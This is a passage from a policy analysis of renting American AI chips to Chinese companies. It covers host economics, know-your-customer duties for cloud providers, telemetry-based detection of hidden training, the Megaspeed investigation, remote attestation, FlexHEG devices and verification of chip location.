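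Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and there are two reasons to discount it. First, Chinese developers seem to avoid American hosts partly because of such surveillance. Those that stay probably have the least to hide, and a company working for the Chinese army could rent for its ordinary work and run its military work on computers in China. Second, a reporting duty would provide much of the useful information without agents reading customers' files. ChinaTalk argues for mandatory customer checks and reporting even if the government never blocks anyone, because officials otherwise cannot tell how much compute China has.

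### Who earns the money?

Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s works out at $80,000 a chip. That is gross revenue, from which the host must pay for the chips, building, electricity, networking and loan interest. The host is Japanese, so the rental income, the second of RAND's two income streams, goes to Japan. Nvidia earns from the original sale either way.

The US Treasury may earn less from rentals than from chip sales. Under the August 2025 deal, it was to collect 15 per cent of revenue from certain chip sales to China (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Rentals do not appear to carry a similar levy, though American hosts pay tax on their profits.

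Renting may also replace some sales. People in the industry told Asia Times that Chinese companies could easily get high-end Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and when Trump approved the H200, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. But TechRepublic reports that ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed it, while also renting abroad. Customers that large seem to want all the compute they can get. For them, the drawbacks of renting include queues, limited allocations and little freedom to customise the system, according to Tom's Hardware, and many would therefore pay more to own the same chip.

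### Which premises need an American host?

| Premise | Data centre in the United States | American company's data centre abroad | Foreign company's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stay within reach | Yes | Yes, if the local government cooperates | No; the host can move or resell them |
| Someone can cut off access | Yes, but officials would need new powers to order it in most cases | Yes, through the parent company | Only if the host complies |
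| Renewals give leverage | To the American company | To the American company | To the foreign company |
| The government can find out who uses the compute | Yes, with a legal demand | Mostly, subject to local law | Only what the host reports |
| American industry earns twice | Yes | Yes | No, only from selling the chips |

None of the five premises fully holds with a foreign host. The middle column matters most in practice, because Oracle's cluster in Johor may be the largest single Chinese rental. The November rule favours such hosts by exempting American companies in Malaysia and the other listed countries. If Chinese tenants moved to these hosts under licence, the arrangement would be much closer to what RAND proposed.

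Malaysia might not welcome that. Tan warns that customer checks imposed by Washington will cost host countries revenue and extend American authority over data centres in their territory, and that some data centres could switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks. For now, Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. The United States also has few people to enforce its rules abroad. According to 정, it had 8 export control officers overseas in 2025 and is raising the number to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds the increase.

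### Does rental defeat the purpose of the embargo?

Critics of rental say it makes no sense to bar a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes this view of data centres in third countries. Tan adds that unrestricted rental weakens the United States' position in negotiations over chip sales, because a customer who can rent a B200 has less need of a licence to buy an H200. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, objects on commercial grounds that data centres full of American chips also run finished Chinese models for customers around the world, which helps those models compete with American ones.

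It is now harder to defend renting on the grounds that individual rentals are small, as in Tan's example of INF Tech. ByteDance's cluster with Aolani is over fifteen times the size of INF Tech's, and by the estimates above, total rentals are around a quarter to a third of China's compute. A stronger defence is that a state can limit the volume of rented compute, as it can limit sales, and can reverse a mistake. But this makes RAND's case one for capped and licensed rental, which is quite different from the open market that existed until November 2026.

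The opposite objection is that restrictions of any kind push China to build its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the United States should therefore keep selling chips to China. Some supporters of controls partly share this concern. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that China's investment could eventually create a supply chain outside American control, and puts China's state chip fund at close to $100 billion.

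One reply is that China is pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy chips, as its lukewarm response to the H200 showed. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence. The other reply is that Chinese production is still small. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. But estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the Trump administration expected 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

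Rhodium Group has modelled both policies. One channels Chinese rental through large American cloud companies as part of a more transactional approach to Beijing. The other restricts rental, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies, counting what they rent:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
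|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the Brookings argument is entirely right, strict controls cause strong Chinese production and rental keeps it weak. In the table, the American lead in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under either policy, and the lead in 2027 is larger under strict controls. Rental would be better only if China's chip industry grew even faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case, or if the money and information from rental outweighed the smaller lead. The model's results depend on stopping smuggling and unregulated rental, which Rhodium considers necessary for both policies. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two.

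### Selling a fixed distance behind the frontier

The main alternative to renting is selling older or weaker chips. Before 2022, American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration replaced that aim with "as large of a lead as possible", and the second Trump administration has partly restored the earlier aim by selling chips about 18 months behind the best.

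Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, think exported chips should be compared with China's best chips rather than America's. The H200 may be old by American standards, but it has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. IFP expected it to remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026. Phillips-Robins and Tan would let American companies sell only chips that match the best ones China makes in quantity, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers better chips than they could buy at home. They would also cap sales to keep total American compute at about 8 or 9 times China's. They put the present ratio between 9 and 12, and calculate that the January 2026 rule could allow up to 2 million H200 sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on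 competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the ratio drops below 10.

A cap of this kind is attractive because it does not depend on a Malaysian host or on anyone monitoring what the buyer does, but it requires officials to know how much compute China has. If their estimate is too low, they will approve too many sales, and the chips will keep working for years after officials discover the error. With rental, they could at least allow less compute under the next licence.

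A ratio also means little if it leaves out rented chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and uses another million abroad. King attributes 16 million to American cloud companies, which is about 9 times China's total without the rented chips and less than 6 times the total with them. A government that limited sales by ratio but left rental unrestricted would soon miss its target.

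Whether renting or selling gives China more compute depends largely on how long the rental lasts. A sold H200 that works for four years supplies four H100-years of processing. A rented B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so the tenant gets the same amount in roughly 21 months. A five-year contract gives the tenant over 11 H100-years, nearly three times as much as the H200 supplies, and on newer hardware. Renting therefore transfers less compute than selling an older chip only if the contracts are short or the supplier is prepared to end them early.

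## Can a cloud provider tell who its customers are?

A government that wants to cap, shorten or end a rental has to know who is renting. It relies on the cloud provider to find out, and the provider relies largely on what the customer says. Banks have long had the same problem, and US law makes them identify their customers, look into who owns them and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of compute, as an alternative to a ban. Companies on the Entity List would need a licence to rent above a threshold, while other Chinese customers could keep renting under closer monitoring.

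*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers do more than check customers' identities. They would also protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify how much compute customers use and for what kind of work, and cut off those who break the rules.

### One application, step by step

A company registered in Singapore might ask a Malaysian host for 4,000 B200s for a year to train a customer service model. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the host would first confirm that the company exists by collecting its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers, and checking them against government registries. This is fairly easy, since the company will have given its bank most of the same documents.

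The host then asks who owns the company. Egan and Heim use the US definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The host needs each owner's name, aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. If a holding company owns the shares, the host has to ask the same questions about the holding company.

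The host then screens the names against the Entity List and the US Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. A match on the Entity List would stop the application unless the US government granted a licence. Other signs are less clear-cut, such as a director who also works for a research institute in a country of concern, money from an unknown source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim want the government to define "high-risk" profiles from such signs and have hosts report the customers who match. Under their proposal, the host might well have to report the Singapore company if a Chinese investor held a 30 per cent stake in it. The November 2026 rule, with its headquarters test, would not necessarily cover the company.

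The customer also describes in general terms what it wants the compute for and names anyone it will sublet to. At this stage the host can do little more than record the answers.

These checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim express in total operations. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month as their paper, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Hosts bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out when a customer will reach such a figure. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and at 40 per cent utilisation the whole cluster would manage:

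4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The company would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 320 days. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, after roughly 160 and 260 days, and would have the host cut off any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks. In practice the host would know much sooner, because it can calculate this from the order and customers usually have to negotiate a purchase of this size with a sales team. Under the November rule, this cluster would be at 12 times the limit on the first day.

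For customers this large, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Once the rental begins, the host watches for orders larger than the stated project needs, heavy data traffic to a country of concern, or signs that a customer who said it would only run a finished model is training one. The host reports what it finds, keeps records of whom it accepted and refused, and suspends the service if the regulator tells it to.

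### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and made them responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. Providers would also have had to tell the department if they knew that a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). A provider that deliberately avoided the facts would have counted as knowing them, as it does under the November rule. The department could also have restricted access for customers involved in cyberattacks.

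The proposal does not appear to have been finalized. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a text collected in March 2025. The proposal's identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in the last days of his first term, but the duty to report training came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Some critics had doubted that the proposal would work. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but told the department that its solutions would be ineffective.

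The rule proposed in 2024 would have mattered most for data centres inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover. Without the proposed rule, a host in Virginia apparently has no general duty to find out whether a tenant is Chinese.

### What a host can infer without reading customer data

A cloud host is likely to know more about how much compute a customer uses than about who the customer is. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can fake much of what it says about itself, including its address and apparent location. It can hardly alter the billing records, which show how many chips it used, of what type and for how long. Power draw, network traffic and chip activity fall between these two in how easy they are to fake. Hosts often collect this data already to keep their equipment running, and a customer can distort it by changing how its job runs, though this would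 probably slow the job.

Billing records put an upper limit on the size of any training run, but they don't show how a customer divided its compute between jobs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers also run experiments. A customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may have trained a model with only a quarter of that, or it may have trained nothing and used all of it to answer users' queries.

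A host can look at the pattern of work to tell training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies with users' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power industry's problems with AI. Chips in training also exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider numerical precision an unreliable guide because companies have trained large models at 8 bits, although training supposedly needs more precise numbers than inference.

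Heim and colleagues reviewed early tests that reached 95 per cent accuracy at sorting AI jobs among ten types of model. They thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a host that has to report customers to a regulator, and they expected worse results outside the laboratory, where hardware and software vary more.

Three studies from 2026 did better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities from sensors built into Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different jobs, including ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of chip, and taught a program to recognise training from the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe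 clamped around the power cables of a single H200 to record the current ten million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked at the electricity supply of a whole data centre. Chips in training calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes the building's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm that a meter taking two readings a second can detect.

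| Study | Where the signal comes from | Result for undisguised jobs | False alarms | Result for the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors in each chip | 98.2% of all jobs classified correctly | 3.06% | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% of all jobs classified correctly | No single rate | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
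| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole site (simulated) | At least 96% of training detected | 1% | At least 87% detected within a day |

The last column covers disguises that were new to the detection program. In Kimpson and colleagues' small training experiments, the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because any large run needs thousands of chips. However, their biggest machine had only eight, and Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data from a model rather than measuring it in a real data centre.

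False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because most customers are not training anything large. Suppose 10 of a host's 1,000 customers are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the host would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be false. Watching for longer reduces false alarms, and Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test was set to raise one for only one innocent site in a thousand. But a harmless job with a rhythm similar to training, such as processing a large batch of documents, could trigger the test every day. A host could reasonably use such alarms to decide whom to question, but not to cut customers off automatically.

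The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which also have to be trained, so a host relying on the exemption has to tell one kind of training from another. All three studies tried only to separate training from other work. The older tests with ten types of model suggest that a host may be able to distinguish kinds of training if the customer isn't hiding anything.

Rahman and Tajdari's method suits a host checking its tenants, because tenants do not control the machine's operating system and can't easily forge the readings. A host that wanted to deceive a regulator could forge them. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for that case, using a meter outside the host's control.

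### What the checks miss

Even a careful host may fail to learn who ultimately benefits from a rental. Shell companies, which exist mainly to hold assets or contracts for someone else, can hide their owners. Outsiders sometimes trace these owners. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. But this research takes time, and a host with an empty data centre and a large loan has little reason to wait for it. Resellers can also hide the customer, because the host knows only the reseller unless it insists on the names of the reseller's customers.

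A customer can also spread its work over several hosts so that none of them sees the total. Banks call this "structuring". After the US government required them to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their deposits, and Congress eventually made that a crime. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) report that several experts thought the compute threshold for checking customers might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters. Hosts would then have to check many more universities and start-ups, and compare payment details and login times across accounts to find those held by the same customer. Other experts in the group thought thresholds could stay high because ordinary research uses far less compute than frontier training.

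Hosts could instead compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, though regulators have said that companies may share information about cyber threats. Heim and colleagues add that a host should monitor how fast a customer computes as well as how much. A customer that trains for a month with each of several hosts in turn might stay below 10²⁶ operations with each of them, but each would see it using an unusually large cluster.

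Civilian companies with military ties are even harder to identify, because every document they submit may be genuine. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian technology companies to share their work with the armed forces. The chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP alleges that the Chinese army has integrated models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer, into its systems. If so, a cloud provider hosting DeepSeek would have helped the army even if it had followed the procedure correctly, confirmed that the company was privately owned and watched it train a chatbot.

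### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in late November 2026, is itself a host. It split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most of the chips came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US has sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military, and went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. In less than three years Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

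In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips did not appear to match the chips running in its known data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Some chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in buildings the reporters did not know about.

US investigators have been asking whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, and whether it is really a Chinese company despite its registration in Singapore. Singapore's police confirmed to CNBC that they were looking into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to CryptoRank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. Neither investigation appears to have led to a public finding on these questions. The Entity List decision shows that US officials consider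 the company a risk, but it did not require them to prove a violation in court. Senator Tom Cotton went further in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by his office (2025), describing the affair as "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries. He also called 7Road a government-owned cloud company, which doesn't match the Times's account.

The November rule expects hosts to determine whether their tenants are Chinese, the same question raised about Megaspeed. The US investigation of Megaspeed became public in October 2025, and the Commerce Department took more than a year after that to act. A compliance officer in Johor with a questionnaire and access to company registries is unlikely to do better in the few weeks before a contract is signed. The case also shows why checks on tenants are not enough. If Megaspeed was under Chinese control, the US government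 was relying on the company it suspected to say who was using the chips.

### Enforcement

Banks' experience suggests that KYC rules achieve little until regulators penalise someone for breaking them. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

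The resulting system is expensive. The US Treasury's financial crimes office had a 2024 budget of $229 million, with funding for 350 staff, and American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, with its 8 export control officers abroad in 2025, has nothing comparable. According to Tan, assessments by the US Government Accountability Office show that the bureau was already struggling to enforce the rules on physical chips. It would need people who can visit data centres and read power logs, but not a bank regulator's resources, because far fewer companies rent large clusters than open bank accounts. Egan and Heim also suggest paying whistleblowers, which may be the cheapest way to learn what a host is hiding.

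So far, companies in the supply chain have had to do much of the checking. Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted three people linked to Super Micro, according to a letter from a group of senators about chip diversion, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). An indictment doesn't prove guilt, but a government that relies on sellers to check their own customers should expect some sellers to ignore violations.

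### A host abroad and a recipient in China

The January 2026 rule also relies on KYC, but there the Chinese buyer of the chips does the checking. It can read Chinese company records more easily than a Malaysian host can, and may know from experience which of its customers work for the army. But it has much less reason to turn them away, and would take a considerable risk by refusing a customer that its own government favoured.

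The United States can also do more about a careless host in Malaysia than about a careless buyer in China. Its officers can ask the Malaysian government for help, inspect the building if they get permission, and stop the host's next shipment of chips. Inside China they would need Beijing's cooperation to check anything. Tang and Tran call it "structurally very difficult" to verify how chips are used there, since buyers can move them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A Malaysian host can also cut off a military tenant once it discovers one, whereas a Chinese buyer that has been serving the army keeps its chips.

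By February 2026, six weeks after the rule took effect, nobody had tested these checks in practice because Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new policy, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

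## Can hardware prove what a chip was used for?

A Chinese company that owns its chips also runs the building, the power meters and the operating system, so it can tamper with almost anything a supplier might use to check on it. The processor may be an exception. Its American designer can build in a secret key before the sale, and the chip can use the key to sign reports that the owner can't forge. Nvidia already sells chips that do this, though mainly so that companies renting a server can check that the host hasn't interfered with it.

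### How a chip reports on itself

This procedure, remote attestation, has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. The chip can sign messages with it, but the owner should have no way to read it. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its software by computing a hash of each part. A hash is a short string of digits that comes out completely different if a single character of the software changes.
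3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number and sends back the result. The owner can't reuse last month's report, because it contains the wrong number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 has such a key and secure boot, which stops a chip from running firmware (its lowest layer of software) that the manufacturer has not signed.

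Nvidia runs the procedure as a service within Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool for companies with many chips. A program on each server collects the signed measurements, and Nvidia compares them with reference values it generates when it builds the firmware. According to Nvidia, the owner sees a pass or fail for each chip, daily or on demand. Intel, a competitor, offers a combined check of a server's main processor and its AI chips, but it forwards the AI chips' part to Nvidia and so depends on Nvidia's reference values.

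Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. This excludes the H200, but the H200 shares the H100's processor, so the limitation is probably in Fleet Intelligence rather than in the chip.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing attestation means that a genuine chip was running approved firmware with approved settings. The chip would pass whether it was training a model to recommend shoes or to guide missiles, because both could use the same firmware. A verifier could also measure the owner's training program, but that would not prove what the model was for, because the difference may lie in the data or in how someone later uses the model.

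Passing the check also shows only what software the chip was running at that moment, so an owner could start the approved software for the check and replace it afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests remedies including checks at random times, a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off, and a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

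Job size is another limitation. Ansari notes that on current chips a verifier could examine a job in the protected mode only if the job runs on a single chip, although Nvidia has said it would add multi-chip support in a later generation. Intel's service can attest several chips in one batch, but confirming the firmware on each of 8,000 chips does not establish what they computed together.

### Four claims to check

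Baker and colleagues ask what one government would need to check if another promised to follow rules on AI. They limit the question to projects that use thousands of chips for months. The party under inspection declares which clusters it has and what it ran on them, and the verifier then has to confirm four claims:

- The declared jobs took place as described.
- Those jobs followed the rules, for instance because the resulting model passed a safety test.
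- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- There are no undeclared clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will cheat on whichever claim is hardest to check. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, the government will hide a cluster and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

The scheme can test any rule expressed in terms of code, data or models. That helps with safety conditions such as a required test, but less with a ban on military use, because the verifier still has to guess what the computation was for. The verifier could look for weapons data in the training set, but Baker and colleagues warn that small models, which their scheme would not catch, are often enough for narrow military purposes. A general chatbot trained on ordinary text would also pass that check, and an army could then use it.

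### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose a Chinese developer is allowed to own 10,000 B200s if it declares every large job and has each new model tested for dangerous abilities. Over 100 days, it trains one model, using 8,000 of the chips for 75 days.

The developer first declares its training code, its data and the weights it saved at the end of each hour, none of which the verifier has checked yet. These are the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would share them only inside a computer that both sides had secured. Even then, checking can expose secrets, as a later section discusses.

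The verifier next asks for workload certificates. To make one, the chips' system software records which code ran during training, which data went in and which weights came out, and signs the record with the chip's key. A limited version is already available as open-source software. If the system is secure, the verifier knows that genuine chips produced the declared model in the declared way. The developer could withhold a certificate for a second, forbidden job, so each chip would also count the certificates it signs, in storage that its owner can't edit. If the count is 40 and the developer submits 38 certificates, the verifier knows that two are missing.

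The weak point is that a developer can disguise what it is doing, for example by labelling forbidden data as something harmless or smuggling out a second model's weights in what looks like ordinary output. The system software therefore has to examine the data moving within the cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The developer might also connect a few chips with altered software to the cluster. To prevent this, the chips would check one another's certificates before exchanging data.

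As a safeguard that doesn't rely on the developer's chips, the verifier can repeat parts of the training. The developer saved its weights hourly, which divides the run into 1,800 segments. The verifier picks 30 at random, starts from the saved weights, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. This takes 240,000 chip-hours, or 20 days on a cluster of 500 B200s. If the developer invented a tenth of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is:

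1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the developer invented only one segment, the chance of catching it falls to 30 in 1,800, or under 2 per cent. That could matter, because one false segment is enough to join the records of two different runs. To guard against this, a verifier can run tests that take little compute on all 1,800 segments, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. It can also require the developer to use the data in a random order that the developer can't choose, and check that each saved model fits the data it was just trained on better than other data.

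After these tests the verifier can be fairly confident that the training happened, but researchers have done only limited experiments with the tests. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier must tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheat can try to stay within that tolerance. In some forms of reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train leading models, the model produces its own data during training, so the order of the data can't be fixed at random in advance.

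The verifier then tests the finished model. Confidential computing, the protected mode mentioned above, is meant to keep the weights hidden from the verifier and the test questions hidden from the developer. Only a small result leaves the chip, perhaps a single pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The verifier learns that the declared model passed, but a pass is only as informative as the test. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of such tests as still in its early stages.

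Finally, the verifier adds up the chips' time. Ten thousand chips supply a million chip-days in 100 days, which the developer might account for like this:

| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| The declared training run | 600,000 |
| Answering users' queries | 300,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained time. This is a twelfth of the declared run, and more than a cluster at the November rule's threshold can do in 90 days. If the other figures are right, the verifier now knows the maximum size of a secret job on these chips.

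The developer has an obvious reason to overstate the computing work it reports. It could claim to have run an experiment three times when it ran it once, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it never performed. A power meter is of limited help, because a chip's utilisation ranges from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job, and has no simple relation to the electricity it draws. The verifier has to estimate how fast an efficient company would have run each job, and question any that took much longer.

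The verifier might conclude that the developer very probably trained the declared model, that the model passed its test, and that any secret run was at most a twelfth as large. A cautious verifier would ask about the missing 50,000 chip-days before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could first request clarification and then, if necessary, investigate more closely, pause the cluster temporarily or impose a partial penalty.

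### Chips that nobody declared

None of these steps shows what the developer did on other chips. The 10,000 B200s in the example have the processing power of about 23,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 have nearly 30 times that much. Chinese companies also have Huawei chips, for which no American company holds the keys.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. This might work for chips that Nvidia makes from now on, but it would be hard to apply to those already in use. It would also require counting the output of China's own chip factories, which Beijing has no reason to allow just in return for some American chips.

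Staff could reveal a hidden cluster where hardware could not. A big AI project needs many people: the papers list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which a verifier could set up with little preparation. They concede that a government could restrict the secret work to a small, closely watched group, and that AI is reducing how many people the work requires.

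A supplier may not need to know about every chip. Baker and colleagues point out that verification is simpler if the verifier only wants to confirm how particular chips were used. That could be enough for an American official who wants to be able to tell Congress that licensed B200s did not train a weapons model. But the licence condition might achieve little in practice, since the developer, like a cloud tenant, could do its military work on other chips. Checking the licensed chips alone also isn't enough if the aim is to prevent anyone in China from training a dangerous model.

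### A secure processor beside the AI chip

AI chips are complicated, and their designers care more about speed than about withstanding a hostile owner, so some researchers would leave the checking to a separate device. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a small secure processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, and all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through the processor. The processor can count operations and keep hashes of the training data. Scher and Thiergart add that it could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with.

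If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers recommend open-source components for the secure processor so that both sides can examine how it works.

A FlexHEG could just report how a chip is used, which would supply the evidence for the kind of inspection described above. It could also block jobs that break a rule, or stop the chip when a licence expires, an arrangement the next section covers. Blocking would help with undeclared clusters, because a smuggled chip would be of little use without permission to run. FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. They suggest that a group of governments could approve permissions jointly.

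A device that monitors the data an AI chip exchanges with neighbouring chips must either analyse it immediately or keep only samples, because the data flows at around a terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost at once. Ansari found no published figure for how much the device would slow the chip down.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method for enforcing one condition, a ban on large training runs. The supplier would group chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The sets could still answer users' queries, because text needs little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing the owner's code. However, advances in training over slow connections are weakening this method. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with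 up to 10 billion weights (small by current standards) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Checking where a chip is

Proving a chip's location is easier than proving its use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can make it seem nearer only by moving it or copying its key.

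Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough for such a system, costing less than $1 million over several years. Signals on real networks travel more slowly and less directly than a beam of light, which makes the measurement less precise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily accurate enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen. It is much less useful for chips sold to China, since a civilian data centre in Beijing may be a short drive from a military one.

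In December 2025 Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence tool as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It told the technology site Wccftech that the tool identified the country a chip was in and contained no kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

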